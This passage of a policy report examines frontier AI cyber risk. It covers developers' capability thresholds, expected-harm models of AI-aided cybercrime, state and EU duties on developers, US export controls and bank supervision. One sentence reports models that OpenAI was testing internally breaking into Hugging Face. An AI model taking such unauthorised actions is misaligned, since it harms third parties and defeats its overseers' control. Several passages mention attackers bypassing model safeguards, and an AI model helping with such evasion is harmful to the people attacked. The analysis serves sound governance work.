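| OpenAI, High | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated use of valuable flaws | OpenAI | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Same as High | Zero-day exploits in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack from a general goal | OpenAI | Safeguards during development as well |
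| Anthropic | None for cyber | None since February 2026 | Anthropic | Nothing automatic |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", with no figure | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add that much expected harm | Google | Internal review of the safety case before release |
| Meta | Network takeover, mass exploitation or widespread fraud, with no figure | Carrying out the described attacks automatically and cheaply | Meta | No release, and at the top level a halt to development |

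Anterola and colleagues find that OpenAI's High threshold and Google's threshold describe roughly the same danger, so a shared minimum standard would be feasible at that level. But the two companies measure the danger differently. A model could reach High because of what it can do in a test, yet stay below Google's threshold because its developer expects few people to misuse it. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold. Google's policy would therefore have no separate level to distinguish a model as capable as Astra from one as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

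### Room for judgement

OpenAI's rating of Astra shows how much the wording leaves open to interpretation. The attacks OpenAI described in most detail were on one browser and one operating-system kernel, and in Irregular's tests Astra broke none of the fully hardened targets. A company that wanted to avoid the top rating could have argued that two systems are not "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a competitor with the same results and a more urgent need for revenue might choose the other, and nobody outside the company could prove it wrong.

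Measurable thresholds reduce this but don't eliminate it, because test results vary by chance. Suppose a policy sets its threshold at success in half of all attempts on a cyber range, and the developer makes ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would reach the threshold about 37 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would miss it about 17 per cent of the time. More attempts reduce both errors. The developer also chooses the computing budget and the surrounding software, which both affect the score.

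Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. Amazon's policy counts only the help a model gives beyond what is already publicly available. Suppose moderately skilled attackers can break into 10 of 100 targets without AI, 35 with a free model and 40 with a company's new model. The new model adds 30 break-ins compared with no AI, but only 5 compared with the free model. Under Amazon's policy, an unchanged model can become acceptable because a free model has caught up. This comparison is sensible for judging the effect of one more release, but if every developer uses it, they can all release dangerous models without crossing their own thresholds.

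A developer can also run out of capability levels to assign. Critical is the top level of OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assesses cyber abilities against it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest range in about a third of the time its predecessor took, but a scale that ends at Critical cannot show that improvement. The EU code would address this because it requires at least one tier that a model has not reached. OpenAI signed the code, so it needs a further tier for Europe even if its own framework lacks one.

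### What outside reviewers found

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Many policies used terms such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about important steps like pausing development. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

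The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which one of the reviewers had helped to design. The review also measured what companies had written down, and a company can behave better or worse than its policy. Anthropic did better than its policy when it restricted the release of Mythos Preview. The more useful figure is 54 per cent, the score a company would get by combining the best practices already in the twelve companies' policies. Stronger policies are therefore evidently possible.

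Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, found that many cyber thresholds are based on narrow tests or scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real attacks. They also found large gaps in coverage. As of January 2026, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had set no threshold, and xAI relied on a "basic refusal policy", which means training its models to refuse harmful requests. The attacker whom CrowdStrike traced in the South Korean bank breaches used an xAI model but relied mainly on one from DeepSeek, which is not among the twelve companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues.

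Anterola and colleagues add that companies often test with private methods that outsiders cannot repeat, so a company can falsely claim to be as careful as its competitors. They fear this will lower standards, because a company that pauses to add safeguards loses time to a competitor that interprets its own threshold more loosely.

The law may encourage vague wording. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A promise to "consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a precise score. Governments could avoid this problem by setting the minimum threshold themselves and publishing enough of it for others to check. The June order sets a minimum threshold but does not publish enough of it for others to check.

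### Defenders need the same abilities

A capability threshold's most basic flaw is that it cannot separate attack from defence. A bank's supplier trying to fix a vulnerability before criminals use it needs a model that can find the vulnerability and, often, build an exploit to show that it matters. An outright ban on models above a certain ability would have kept GPT-6 Cyber from the people who used it to repair Linux and Firefox.

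The policies deal with this by controlling access. OpenAI sells Astra to the public with safeguards and gives GPT-6 Cyber to approved defenders. The June order goes further by directing officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, including community banks, get covered models where appropriate. A small bank can therefore get a model sooner because the model has crossed the threshold.

This is a reasonable answer as long as the right defenders get early access. Large banks and technology companies almost certainly will. The simulations suggest that small and medium-sized banks that share a supplier are more exposed, and that the supplier needs the model more than they do because it writes the patches. Axios reported in August that it was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access under the American scheme, or whether they could include foreign governments.

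## Estimating expected harm from cyber misuse

A developer whose model has crossed a capability threshold still does not know how much damage the model is likely to cause, or how much of that damage a safeguard would prevent. Several research groups have tried to estimate both, so that thresholds could be based on expected harm as well as test scores.

### The formula

For one kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is:

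expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In symbols, H = A × T × P × L. Researchers calculate H for attackers with AI and for attackers without it, and the difference is the uplift.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to nine kinds of attack. Its estimates for attackers without AI draw on threat intelligence data, case studies of past attacks and reviews by cybersecurity experts.

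Because the four factors are multiplied together, errors in them compound. A researcher who overestimates every factor by 50% gets an estimate about five times too high.

### An invented example

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year to rob banks, and each success costs $20 million. At a 2 per cent success rate, their 1,000 attempts produce 20 successes and $400 million of losses. If AI raises the rate to 4 per cent, losses reach $800 million. AI would then add $400 million a year in losses, though each theft would be far below $1 billion.

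If AI also adds a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a financial breakdown costing $500 billion, the expected harm rises by $500 million a year.

| Invented risk | Expected harm added per year | Loss in one incident | $1 billion single-incident rule | Expected-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank thefts | $400 million | $20 million | Does not count | Slightly smaller risk |
| Financial breakdown | $500 million | $500 billion | Counts | Slightly larger risk |

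A single-incident rule, like the one in California's law, counts only the breakdown. An expected-harm rule treats the breakdown and the thefts as nearly equal risks, and would rank the thefts higher if the chance of a breakdown were below 0.08 per cent. The choice affects where a developer spends its safety budget, because a safeguard that prevented half of the added thefts would be worth $200 million a year under an expected-harm rule and nothing under a single-incident rule.

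An average also hides how losses are spread over time. Banks can budget for thefts that happen every year, but the breakdown would cost nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and might be unaffordable in the other. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a certain amount. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) similarly warns against settling too early on a simplified score when a risk could cause harm in several ways.

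### Turning a test score into an estimate

Hacking tests do not measure how many criminals will use a model or how much their victims will lose, so Murray and colleagues used expert judgement to estimate these. They chose two tests: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked nine cybersecurity experts to suppose that criminals had an AI able to solve every task up to a given point in the ranking. The experts estimated each factor in the formula, discussed their answers and estimated again. Each gave a best guess and a range, and a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a range for the total.

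Getting estimates from human experts took so much work that they covered only one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, an AI model played five imaginary experts. On the attack that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the imaginary ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The method's results therefore depend heavily on who answers the questions.

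The results suggested that AI models from late 2025 increased the harm from seven of the nine kinds of attack. For the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large firms, the imaginary experts expected AI tools to slow attackers down or mislead them. That expectation fits poorly with the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude carried out most of the operation.

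### From $500 billion to a threshold

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues applied the same approach to Claude Mythos Preview, but chose most of the numbers themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They describe the results as illustrations, not forecasts.

They first divided cybercrime into ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing by unskilled criminals to national-scale operations by states. They combined the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker into one figure for attempts each year.

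The baseline without AI comes from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on surveys of victims in Britain and the United States and on worldwide security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion.

Anterola and colleagues then divided the $500 billion among the ten kinds of attack. For phishing, they assumed 80 million attempts, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which makes $80 billion. Because they chose the figures to add up to $500 billion, the individual estimates are not independent evidence, and some look implausible. For national-scale attacks, they assumed 12 attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and a loss of $10 billion per success. This implies more than one loss the size of NotPetya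 every year, but the public record contains very few.

By one estimate, if anyone could rent Mythos Preview, phishing attempts would rise by 20 per cent, or 16 million, and 12 per cent of the extra attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion in harm. Ransomware attempts against large companies would rise by 10 per cent, or 5,000, and 60 per cent of these would succeed at $4 million each, adding $12 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack in the estimate, AI would add $67.9 billion in harm a year.

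That total applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts. Criminals who already attack large companies would presumably use the model too. If their success rate also rose from 50 to 60 per cent, ransomware against large companies would cost another $20 billion.

The 60 per cent is Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step practice attack, which it completed in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues chose this attack as their main test after looking for tests that the best models had not yet mastered, that other researchers had checked and that resembled real attacks. They rejected Cybench because the best score on it had reached about 93 per cent.

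However, the test score affects only two of the ten kinds of attack. For a model that never completed The Last Ones, the estimated harm would still be $49.9 billion. Nearly three quarters of the estimate therefore does not depend on the ability being tested. That portion comes mostly from the assumption that AI would help unskilled criminals make more attempts.

The next step is to adjust the total for who can use the model.

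| Who can use the model | Assumed exposure compared with public access | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| The public | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Approved customers only | 0.1–9%, highest for states | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Almost none | Less than $0.01 billion |

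The exposure percentages are guesses. Anterola and colleagues present them as targets for auditors to check, not as evidence that any company's safeguards achieve them. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows.

The paper takes its $1 billion limit from the state laws and acknowledges that a yearly worldwide total differs from the damage from one incident. As an annual limit, $1 billion is too low to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. It equals 0.2 per cent of the baseline, and even the model that never completed The Last Ones would exceed it about fifty times over.

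Under the proposed threshold, a model would need stronger safeguards if it completed The Last Ones even occasionally within a budget of 100 million tokens, because no model had completed it before 2026. This threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Higher levels would cover finding flaws without human help and breaking into hardened targets.

To avoid relying on a single lucky run, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But a single success always meets this requirement. For example, one success in ten attempts gives a 95 per cent interval that starts at about 0.25 per cent. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 per cent would fix this for ten attempts, since two successes would then be needed.

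The proposed threshold has also quickly become less useful. By the summer, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The threshold still shows which models need safeguards, but it cannot distinguish between the strongest ones.

### The Bayesian-network proposal

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues proposed basing thresholds on a Bayesian network, a diagram of how uncertain variables affect one another. Each node represents a variable and the probability of each of its possible states, and arrows show which nodes influence others. In their phishing example, one node represents how well AI writes, another how well email filters work, and the last whether an employee opens a malicious email.

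A small network shows how the calculation works. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI writes half of all phishing emails, and that filters stop 90 per cent of ordinary ones and 80 per cent of those written by AI. In an experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on 12 per cent of ordinary phishing messages and 54 per cent of those from an automated AI system. An ordinary email would then succeed 1.2 per cent of the time and one written by AI 10.8 per cent of the time, with an average of 6 per cent. We can also use the network in reverse to calculate that, if an email has succeeded, there is a 90 per cent chance that AI wrote it.

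The probabilities come from different kinds of evidence. Tests of AI models can show how well they write or plan, past records can show how many attacks occur, and trials of filters can show how many attacks they stop. Where data are scarce, researchers can use experts' estimates, giving more weight to more confident experts. For example, if an expert estimates a success rate of 20 per cent, researchers might give that estimate the weight of 50 observations. If 20 of 50 real attacks then succeed, a rate of 40 per cent, the estimate rises to 30 per cent.

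The proposal doesn't give a damage figure or a numerical threshold. Its numbers are possible inputs for the phishing network, such as an industry group's count of 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier. For defence, one study found that an AI model detected 97.25 per cent of phishing messages with no false alarms. A finished network could give the probability that a risk is "intolerable", but Jackson and colleagues say society has to decide what that word means.

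Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network for their calculation, so the two approaches overlap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares them, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Murray's method follows a particular attack through to a loss in dollars, whereas the January proposal focuses on how attackers' abilities and defences affect each other.

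A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show attackers responding to a new defence and defenders responding in turn. It can also become unmanageable, because a node that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

### Where the estimates are weak

Researchers cannot observe many of the numbers they need. Criminals rarely publish failed attacks, and victims often keep successful ones quiet. Public lists of software flaws usually do not record whether AI helped find or exploit them. Comparing attackers who use AI with those who do not is also getting harder, because fewer attackers now work without it. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues suggests that the only reliable way to measure uplift may eventually be to recruit people and compare their results with and without AI.

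Neither Murray's calculation nor Anterola's accounts for defenders using AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from less skilled attackers, their total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion, which is still far above $1 billion.

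Success in a test may not carry over to real attacks. Anterola and colleagues estimate in two ways how often a skilled criminal with AI would succeed against a large company. The practice attack gives 60 per cent, but multiplying the estimated chances of completing each stage gives 8.4 per cent. They use the higher number without resolving the disagreement. Using the lower one would reduce their estimate of the added harm from ransomware and data theft at large companies from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. AISI's practice network had no defenders, which is a good reason to think 60 per cent is too high for a well-protected company.

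Rare, catastrophic attacks are the hardest part of expected harm to estimate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a few such attacks may account for much of the total, and that experts find it difficult to allow for them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

In Anterola's calculation, by contrast, AI adds only about $10 million a year in expected harm from attacks on critical infrastructure and national-scale attacks combined. The largest single loss it includes is $10 billion, so it leaves out the kind of financial breakdown that authorities fear. The breakdown in the invented example, which has a 0.1 per cent chance, would add about fifty times as much expected harm as those two kinds of attack combined.

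Past experience cannot show whether a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of a breakdown is a reasonable guess. Even 30 years without a breakdown would rule out only yearly chances above about 10 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The expected harm from a $500 billion breakdown could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $50 billion a year.

### Why researchers publish the numbers anyway

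Murray and colleagues argue that publishing a number lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "severe" may mean very different dangers, but if one expects 100 successful attacks a year and the other expects 1,000, they know what to investigate. They note that nuclear power and aviation also took decades to develop reliable methods, and for now they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

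The workshop paper adds that nobody can fully check a model of catastrophes without waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. It recommends comparing several models, as weather forecasters do. Two models may give different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent the most, and that answer may be all a decision-maker needs.

The case for using the estimates to compare safeguards is convincing. In Anterola's figures, limiting a model to approved customers reduces the added harm about two-hundredfold, while safety filters reduce it by less than half. Restricting access would still be much better even if the estimate for approved customers were ten times too low. Auditors could test the assumption behind that estimate, for example by measuring how often a criminal with a false identity gets approved.

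The case for using the estimates to set a legal limit is much weaker. Jackson and colleagues note that most risk models cover only some of the possible attacks and so tend to underestimate the total, whereas a safety limit needs a cautious upper estimate. A developer could also choose assumptions that keep its estimate below almost any limit. Even with no commercial interest involved, the estimates from Murray's human and simulated experts differed by more than a factor of ten in places.

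## Duties on AI developers and financial firms

Lawmakers imposed duties before reliable estimates of the expected harm were available. Developers must protect their models from theft, explain how they limit misuse and report serious incidents, while supervisors expect banks to prepare for attacks that these measures do not prevent.

### Protecting the model from theft

California, New York and Illinois address the theft of model weights in almost identical words. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from tampering or transfer by outsiders or its own staff.

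The texts differ only slightly. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" this security, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" it. The Illinois General Assembly kept California's wording but gave developers until 2028 to publish a framework.

None of these laws sets a minimum level of security. A developer must follow its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little, as with capability thresholds.

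The meaning of "unreleased" could also be disputed when a company sells access to a model over the internet without giving customers its weights. Those weights probably still count as unreleased, because the acts use a separate term, "deploy", for making a model available to others. If they did not, the duty would end just as the model became well known and worth stealing.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act is stricter. The developer of a model with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so accurately describing poor security would not be enough. The Act does not define "adequate", but a company that signs the EU's code of practice must name the kinds of attacker it is protecting against, including its own insiders. The code's security commitment does not cover any model that is less capable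 than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from such a model, but each release of a strong open-weight model can end the commitment for some closed models.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares four ways to make AI developers improve their security. The comparison draws on interviews and on seven American security programmes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

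| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government sets and enforces by law | High | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of federal contracts | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | Low |

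These ratings reflect the researchers' judgement rather than measurements. The state laws combine the first and last approaches, because they require developers to have a security policy but let them decide what goes in it.

The strictest option would require developers to defend models trained with more than 10^26 operations against foreign intelligence services. Government hackers would test the defences, and developers would have to report unauthorised access within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. The state laws usually require developers to report a theft of model weights only after someone dies or is injured.

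The best evidence in the RAND report concerns companies that assess their own security. For years, American health regulators relied mainly on organisations to assess how well they protected patients' records. When the regulators audited a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019, auditors also found that Defense Department contractors who had vouched for their own security did not consistently use measures such as multi-factor authentication. The department now requires many contractors to pass an independent assessment. AI developers may be more careful than hospitals because their model weights are so valuable to them, but a published framework is weak evidence that they are.

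### Controlling who uses the model

The frameworks must also explain how a developer decides that a model is dangerous and what safeguards it then applies. When a large developer releases a frontier model, or a "substantially modified" version of one, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer sets the criteria for a substantial modification, which could determine whether an upgrade like the one Anthropic made to Mythos Preview without renaming it requires a new summary.

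None of the three states requires a developer to refuse customers. Anthropic and OpenAI created their restricted-access programmes themselves and chose different ways to admit people.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview. The first partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. More than 50 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. According to *When machines attack*, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June. Members include the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks.

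OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February, checks users' identities instead of starting from a short list of partners. Approved defenders get fewer refusals when they ask for help with authorised security work. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained this model to accept more security requests than the public GPT-5.5, but did not intend it to be much more capable.

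Developers can admit far more defenders by checking applicants' identities than by inviting a list of partners, but they will also make more mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are criminals. A check that catches 95 per cent of the criminals and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of everyone else would admit 5 criminals and exclude 495 honest defenders. A stricter check would probably exclude more criminals and more honest defenders.

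The public and restricted versions of an AI system can also be the same underlying model with different safeguards. This was true of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the public, and Mythos 5, which it gave to selected defenders. Someone who bypassed Fable's safeguards could therefore get some of the capabilities Anthropic meant to reserve for vetted users. This possibility led to the US government's most forceful intervention so far.

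### The export controls of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US government issued an export-control directive, and Anthropic disabled both models for foreign users. *When machines attack* attributes the directive to concern that a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards might let people use it to find software vulnerabilities. Americans evidently lost access too, because the commerce secretary later allowed 100 vetted US organisations, including banks and government agencies, to use Mythos 5. Fable 5 remained unavailable until Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass. The government lifted the controls on 1 July.

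The controls worked in a narrow sense, since the company fixed the problem that worried officials, but it is much less clear that they made banks safer. AISI had already described an automated method of defeating even the best safeguards, so fixing one weakness probably left others. The government also cut off defenders abroad, since any foreign Glasswing member that had started to use Mythos 5 lost access to it ten days after Anthropic expanded Glasswing to more countries.

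Foreign supervisors noticed the controls. On 24 June, while the controls were still in force, a member of the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) gave a speech on frontier AI and cyber risk. *When machines attack* cites the speech for APRA's view that frontier AI creates "sovereign access risks", meaning that another country's decision about an AI provider could disrupt a firm's critical work. For example, a bank that scans its software with an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to that model.

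### Reports, audits and fines

| State | Start date | Deadline for reporting | Maximum fine | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Not required |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Not required |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Every year |

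The California date comes from Alston & Bird, the New York date from Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates from Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. That may be days before an investigation confirms it, so the difference between the deadlines can be larger than the numbers suggest.

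All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. An attack about to halt a payment system would not usually meet that test, however much money was at stake.

Even a 24-hour deadline is too long to stop an attack in which the intruder gains privileged access in under three hours. A prompt report still helps protect the next victim. However, the developer sends it to state officials, who may share it with other parts of government but have no stated duty to warn banks. The reporting clauses also do not require the developer to tell the victim. Australia's government waited weeks to hear about the break-in to its Medicare database, and a similar delay would be possible under these laws.

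Large developers must also send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. These summaries could reveal unauthorised AI actions early, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing internally. They are normally due every three months. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule on its own, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

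Europe has stricter rules for some of these incidents. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach such as the theft of weights, whether or not anyone was hurt.

European fines can also be much larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. In the American states, a first fine of $1 million would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company large enough to receive one, so it would matter mainly because of the bad publicity.

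Smaller companies that train frontier models face even less pressure. They must also report critical safety incidents, but these fines apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

Illinois has the strongest oversight of the three. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its final law.

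The health and defence audits suggest that Illinois made the better choice. But the auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough to stop a thief. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

These state laws could face a challenge in court. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws likely targets. When Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

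### Why New York chose its financial regulator

Developers in California report to an emergency services office, and those in Illinois report to an emergency management agency and the attorney general. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, although most of the companies the office will oversee are not financial firms. No reason for this placement appears in the clauses that create the office or in the law firms' summaries of the act.

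There are plausible reasons to put the office in this department. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade. It also supervises many of the banks and insurers that an AI-enabled attack could hit. It will therefore hear from developers about dangerous incidents and from banks about their defences, and could connect the two faster than separate agencies would. Large developers will pay for the office in shares that the department sets, so its budget need not compete with schools and roads.

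The arrangement also gives New York an unusual ability to try to fix gaps in its law without waiting for a new act. The office can write rules, including additional reporting requirements, whereas California's agency has no such broad power. It could, for instance, try to require reports of break-ins that caused no injury, though a developer might argue in court that this went beyond what the legislature intended.

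### What supervisors ask of banks

On 21 May 2026, the same New York department sent two letters to the financial firms it supervises. One warned their heads of information security about frontier models, and the other listed measures for any period of heightened danger.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), NYDFS advises firms to fix known vulnerabilities sooner and tell critical suppliers exactly what to fix. It also advises them to have people check AI-written code before using it and to make sure their alarms would reveal an intruder quickly.

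Neither letter creates a new legal requirement, but both indicate what examiners will expect, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A bank that ignored the advice might not break any rule, but it might still have to explain why at its next examination. Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether firms have shortened their patching deadlines and tested their back-ups.

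*When machines attack* describes similar guidance elsewhere. The European Central Bank has written to bank chief executives and asked banks to use the AI tools they already have to search for even minor flaws. Canada's banking supervisor expects boards to receive timely information about how faster attacks could affect their defences. Australia's securities regulator told firms to patch faster and to test whether their most important controls still work.

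Some authorities focused on sharing information. APRA encouraged organisations with early access to frontier models to pass on what they learned, which would help small banks that Anthropic and OpenAI had not admitted to their programmes. Singapore's central bank set up a task force with the country's banking association to exchange information and write guidance.

*When machines attack*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that supervisors are speeding up existing practice rather than building new regimes for AI. It argues that the foundations of good security have hardly changed, but that firms need to act on them much faster. In Britain, a joint group of authorities and financial firms expects in its guidance that the time for fixing flaws will shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. The paper does say that firms running their own AI agents need some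 additional measures, such as activity logs, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop an agent.

This approach fits the attacks of autumn 2026, most of which used familiar weaknesses. It also fits Verizon's data, in which attackers got in through unpatched or otherwise vulnerable software in 31 per cent of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13 per cent. A separate rulebook for AI would have to repeat most of the existing one, and banks would spend time working out which applied.

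However, telling banks to work faster helps less when they have not done the work at all. The inspections in South Korea found common gaps in patching and monitoring, although both had been standard advice for years. More inspections might help more than another letter to banks. Germany's supervisor has set up a division for targeted inspections, which take far less time than full reviews.

Supervisors may also have to tolerate more service interruptions. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that supervisors should treat planned downtime for urgent patches as responsible security and not as an operational failure. The argument is sound, although banks have an interest in lenient treatment. If a supervisor criticises every hour a payment service is offline, the bank has a reason to delay fixing a dangerous flaw until the weekend.

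The hardest problem is software that a bank cannot repair itself. New York's cybersecurity rule does not directly bind most suppliers, so banks have to impose its requirements on them by contract. A large bank can insist on a two-day deadline for patches, but a small one may have to accept its supplier's terms.

### How well the duties fit the danger

The attacker who broke into nine Mexican agencies used ordinary paid access to Claude Code, so even perfect security for model weights would not have stopped the attack. Safeguards and account bans address this kind of misuse, but the attacker got around some of the safeguards.

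Duties on large American developers are also a poor way to reach attackers who use open-weight models. The attacker CrowdStrike traced in South Korea relied mainly on a Chinese model. The state definitions do not exempt foreign or open-weight models, and New York's law can apply to any frontier model operating in the state. But a developer may fall below the computing or revenue thresholds, and an American attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in the United States.

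Supporters of the duties can reply that even a temporary delay is valuable, because defenders can use the months before open-weight models catch up to repair their systems. How much they gain depends on how fast they work. Suppose a new model could exploit 1,000 flaws in banks' software and attackers get an equivalent model five months later. If banks and their suppliers fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, 328 will be left. If they fix only 5 per cent a month, 774 will be left, and most of the benefit of the delay will be lost.

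This is a good reply, and it means that the duties on developers and banks depend on each other. It also explains why securing weights matters despite the Mexican case. If a thief published the newest model's weights, the delay would end at once and restrictions on customers would achieve very little.

Another reply is that developers can often read attackers' requests, so their reports would supply evidence that nobody else has. With enough of these reports, officials could compare what attackers of similar skill achieved with different models, and estimate with less guesswork how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities.

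Current laws will produce little of this evidence, because none of the recorded attacks on banks would clearly require a report. Reports of smaller attacks and failed attempts would be more useful for measuring how much AI helps attackers, and developers could supply them in bulk without naming customers. Developers would reasonably worry about the cost and their users' privacy, but they already investigate many of the accounts involved before banning them.

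### Voluntary access or a licence

The federal government has so far relied on developers' cooperation. An earlier draft of the June order would have given the government access to covered models up to 90 days before release. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, President Trump postponed signing on 21 May because the order might hinder AI development. The final version reduced the period to 30 days and ruled out a mandatory licence.

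Supporters of voluntary access argue that a licence would slow useful products and protect large companies from smaller competitors. The RAND report gives this some support. It predicts that government-enforced security standards would impose the highest costs, and finds that small businesses have struggled with the security rules for defence contractors. A voluntary scheme is also easier to change, which helps when models improve every few months.

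The argument for making security duties mandatory is that a developer bears only part of the losses if its model harms a bank's customers. Mitch and colleagues also warn that competing firms can all underinvest in security because each expects the others to do so. A common legal standard removes that reason to underinvest because it also binds firms that would not follow a voluntary one.

From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of oversight. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The rule is a step towards licensing, but it is closer to business registration because the statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts and includes nothing about how dangerous a model is.

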